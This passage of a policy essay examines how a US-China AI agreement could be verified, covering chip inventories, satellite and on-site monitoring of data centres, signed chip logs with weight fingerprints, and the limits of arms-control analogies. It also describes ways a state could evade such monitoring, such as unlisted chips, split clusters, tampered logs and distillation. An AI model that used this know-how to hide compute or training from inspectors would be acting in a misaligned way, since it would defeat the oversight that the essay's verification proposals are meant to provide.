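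Counting the chips China produces would require Beijing's consent, perhaps to monitors at the gates of chip factories, as at Votkinsk. Inspectors could then check serial numbers in data centres against a list of those chips. If two percent of the listed chips were missing, a random sample of 150 from the list would have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one missing chip, though it would not detect chips that were never listed.

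An honest Chinese inventory would also show Washington which banned chips had reached China, and American officials could use it to close the smuggling routes. Export controls therefore give Beijing a strong reason to refuse even this first step. To get the inventory, Washington might have to promise not to act against chips already in China.

Large data centres are fairly easy to find because satellites can photograph the buildings, cooling equipment and power lines. A cluster of 100,000 H200s would draw roughly 140 megawatts, including servers and cooling. A cluster of 10,000 would draw about 14 megawatts and could pass for a factory or an ordinary commercial data centre. An operator could also divide the chips among several buildings. Photographs cannot show which chips are inside, so monitors would need declarations and visits.

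Revealing the locations of its data centres is less dangerous for China than revealing its missile bases, because it does not depend on hidden data centres to deter a nuclear attack. Beijing might treat a commercial data centre much like a chemical plant, where it already accepts foreign inspectors. Getting it to accept them at a centre that also did military work would be much harder.

The main gap is knowledge of how an operator uses its chips. From outside, analysts might be able to tell that a data centre is busy, but not whether it is training a new model or answering users' questions. Daley notes that monitors might need to know how the chips are connected, how busy they are, what passes over the network and what the training involves. Even a series of totals could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of breakdowns could reveal how reliable a country's chips are.

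Finding an undeclared site would depend on evidence such as unexplained power use or chip purchases. Confirming a suspected site would probably require a visit, and neither country would readily let the other search any building it chose. The United States itself dropped its demand for suspect-site visits in 1987.

Employees may be a better source of information about secret AI work. Western leaders confronted Gorbachev about Soviet germ weapons only after a defector came forward. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) includes whistleblower programmes among six approaches that states could combine. An American engineer who learned of a secret training run could tell a journalist or a member of Congress, but a Chinese engineer would run a far greater risk by speaking out. China could accept inventories and data-centre visits without opening up politically, but its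 closed politics would make hidden sites harder to find.

Both countries would have secrets at stake.

| What monitors check | What they might learn about China | What they might learn about the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Chip inventories | Smuggling routes and the output of Chinese factories | The size of military and intelligence computing stocks |
| Data-centre locations | Sites that serve the armed forces | Sites that serve the armed forces, and weak points in the power supply |
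| Chip use | Shortages and unreliable chips | Training methods and the timing of new models |
| Undeclared sites | Secret facilities unrelated to AI | Secret facilities, and trade secrets of companies outside the AI industry |

### Records made by the chips

At Votkinsk, a restricted X-ray showed inspectors the length of one rocket stage and almost nothing else of the missile. Researchers hope that records made by AI chips could similarly show how much computation a training run used without revealing the model.

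In one possible design, each chip contains a secret key that its owner cannot read or copy. At intervals, the chip records how much work it has done, adds a fingerprint of the weights in its memory, and signs the entry with the key. The fingerprint is a short number calculated from the weights. It changes if the weights change, but nobody can use it to recover them. An operator could still alter or destroy entries, but this would leave a visible break because each entry also contains a fingerprint of the one before.

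Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes how monitors might use such fingerprints. A laboratory would keep detailed information about each training run. Monitors would collect fingerprints from a sample of chips, and the laboratory would have to prove that a permitted run had produced them, for example by repeating short parts of the training on computers that both sides trusted. If a chip had been used for a secret run, its fingerprints would not match any declared run. The method also requires control of the chip supply, since a country could otherwise use chips that keep no records.

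This arrangement would be weaker in some respects than the one at Votkinsk, where American inspectors operated the X-ray machine themselves. The inspected country would own and guard the chips and could spend years trying to break their protections. China might also suspect that an American chip was reporting more than the agreement allowed, and the United States might suspect that a Chinese chip was leaving out information it was required to report. Baker and colleagues also consider attaching separate monitoring devices to the chips. Both governments could help design these devices and take samples apart.

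The technology for verifying an AI agreement is not ready for a treaty. In 2025 Baker and colleagues wrote that many of the tools they described had not yet been built or stress-tested. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes research on basic components and overall schemes, and calls for many more teams to develop complete designs.

Daley also calls for filterability, by which he means that the inspected side should be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on, rather than having to trust them to ignore its secrets. The radiation sensors at Votkinsk gave Soviet staff some of this protection. Daley cites recent work that measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, but he considers it a matter of conjecture whether such protection would hold against a hostile state.

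### Preparing before a treaty

In 2023 Baker drew a fairly hopeful conclusion from the nuclear record. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* argues that, with preparation, governments could reduce the problems of AI verification to a level that nuclear negotiators managed. They would need affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and an initial, incomplete verification system that they could expand quickly once they had the political will.

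IFP, an American think tank, recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with China to develop guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare verification measures. The history of INF and START supports this advice, since Sandia's work on factory monitoring and the START trial inspections both began before Washington and Moscow signed the treaties. Amodo cites the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 as an inspiration. In an AI version of that experiment, each country might train a small, harmless model while the other's engineers tried to measure the computation it used, so neither would have to expose an advanced model.

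But preparation can take a long time. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later went into the nuclear test ban's verification system. Daley thinks AI is changing too fast for such long preparation and recommends short rounds of testing, perhaps beginning with unofficial or parallel national exercises. These exercises could start without a treaty, but they might lead nowhere, as the unofficial nuclear talks between American and Chinese experts did.

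### Whether China would cheat while America complied

Dodge and Hochberg, writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, reject the idea of an AI agreement with China. They argue that China wants AI arms control because it intends to cheat. They say the Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies broke a treaty that American courts would force American companies to obey. They also argue that China would gain by slowing everyone else down, because it is behind in advanced models and chips. They see China's 2025 proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organization as an attempt to write the rules to its own advantage.

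The first argument is strong, especially for undeclared sites. American courts, journalists and employees would make a large secret run risky for an American company, and China has much weaker independent checks. The Soviet germ weapons programme shows how much a closed state can hide after signing a treaty, but that treaty had no inspectors. The INF Treaty did have them, and the Soviet Union destroyed every missile it had declared under it. Dodge and Hochberg also claim that arms control treaties limited what Washington could learn about the weapons covered. This is hard to reconcile with START, which gave the United States missile test data and regular access to nuclear bases.

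The argument about slowing down applies better to the agreement Scher and colleagues propose than to a duty to declare training runs, which would not limit their size. It also implies that China wants a treaty more than its 2026 statements suggest, since they cover only dialogue and coordination.

Dodge and Hochberg's technical objection is that the same model can write a legal brief and then a fraudulent email, with no change that an inspector could see. This is true of finished models, and a rule about training would not address it. They also say that computing time, weights and engineering talent cannot be inspected or capped at all. Yet they want Washington to impose strict controls on chips, cloud access and hardware already in circulation. Enforcing those controls would mean tracking many of the same things without China's cooperation. The smuggling cases are a serious problem for a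 treaty, but also for export controls.

### When better analysis reveals too much

Daley agrees that monitoring could work in principle but doubts that technical progress will necessarily make an agreement easier. Software that can detect a secret training run in a mass of records can also find other secrets in them. A government would have to consider what its rival could infer from the data now and what better AI might extract from stored copies years later.

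He describes a cycle in which a country that fears such leaks releases less data, so its rival is less certain that it is complying. Domestic opponents of the agreement use the uncertainty to demand a higher standard of proof. Meeting that standard requires more access, which increases the fear of spying.

Better analysis can help or hurt an agreement, depending on whether it increases the chance of catching a violation faster than it increases the damage from leaked secrets. If new software doubles both, the trade-off between transparency and security stays about the same. Daley shows how the damage could grow faster, but does not establish that it will.

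His point about domestic opponents is better supported, because the long argument over test-ban inspections went much the same way. An AI treaty would invite similar disputes about the smallest undeclared run that monitors must be able to find, how quickly they must find it, and how to count a run split among several companies. Daley suggests that experts test each proposed way of cheating under conditions agreed in advance, with the funding disclosed and the tests repeated independently. In sensitive cases, a panel with security clearance could publish its conclusions without explaining how to cheat.

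### Where the missile comparison fails

A missile is gone once crews have cut it apart, but a trained model is a set of computer files that its owner can copy to another building. No inspector could confirm that every copy of a banned model had been deleted. Monitoring therefore has to focus on training, which takes time and a lot of equipment, and it has to detect a banned run before it finishes. An inspector who found an SS-20 six months late could still have it destroyed, but monitors who discovered a training run after someone had copied the model could not prevent its use.

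A country could also acquire a capable model without a large training run. It could steal a model's weights, download weights that a developer had published, or train a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one. Dodge and Hochberg say that the Chinese company DeepSeek almost certainly trained on the outputs of Western models. Its R1 model, released in January 2025, reportedly cost less than $6 million to train.

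A compute threshold would also become outdated as algorithms, the methods used to train and run models, improve. An SS-20's dimensions stayed the same, but the compute needed to reach a given level of ability keeps falling. If that amount halved every year, then after three years a developer could reach the ability that once required the full threshold with an eighth of the compute, and 10,000 hidden chips would need about five weeks instead of ten months. Developers can also improve a finished model's answers by giving it more computing time to reason, without another training run. The two governments would have to keep revising the threshold, and each reduction would bring more companies under monitoring. Daley accepts that training compute is only a temporary warning sign.

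The United States and the Soviet Union had roughly equal strategic forces when they negotiated START, but the United States and China have no agreed parity in AI. Bessent thinks China's chip industry is probably many years behind, and he calls the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. A government that expects its lead to become permanent has little reason to warn its rival about new models.

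But Moscow accepted unequal cuts in the INF Treaty, giving up 1,000 more missiles than Washington, because it badly wanted the Pershing IIs out of Europe. An AI agreement would likewise need to offer each side something it valued. China might want warning of models with dangerous cyber abilities. In April 2026 Anthropic, an American AI company, disclosed that its Mythos Preview model had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system. Washington might want similar warning if it were no longer sure of its lead.

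The most obvious American concession would be access to chips, which Washington now restricts. Even this might not be enough. Bessent said China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own supply.

### Chinese inspectors in American laboratories

Private ownership did not prevent inspections under the INF Treaty, but the Soviet inspectors at a private factory in Utah only had to watch the gate. An AI laboratory's most valuable product can be sent over a network, so watching the gate would reveal very little. Monitors would have to examine the laboratory's computing records.

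American AI laboratories would probably resist Chinese inspections. Chhabra (2025) told the Senate on Anthropic's behalf that the company bars access to its models from China and by majority Chinese-owned companies anywhere. Anthropic is therefore unlikely to welcome Chinese officials inspecting how it trains its models.

Some people in the industry want international restraint. According to IFP, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government in July 2026 to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), called for slower improvement in AI models. He also warned against leaving the technology in the hands of authoritarian powers. The industry could hardly trust China to slow down without access to check, and Beijing would demand the same access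 in return.

Congress could require AI companies to cooperate, but the companies would lobby for exemptions. Drug companies were also hostile to Russian visits in the 1990s. AI companies might accept inspectors more readily if they came from an international body, visited data centres rather than research offices, and saw only the records needed to check a declaration. This arrangement might suit Beijing too, because it resembles inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

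Suitable inspectors would be hard to find. They would need to understand advanced AI training well enough to recognise a false record, and many people with that knowledge work for the companies being inspected or for their competitors. An inspector who later returned to a rival laboratory could bring useful knowledge with them without copying any files.
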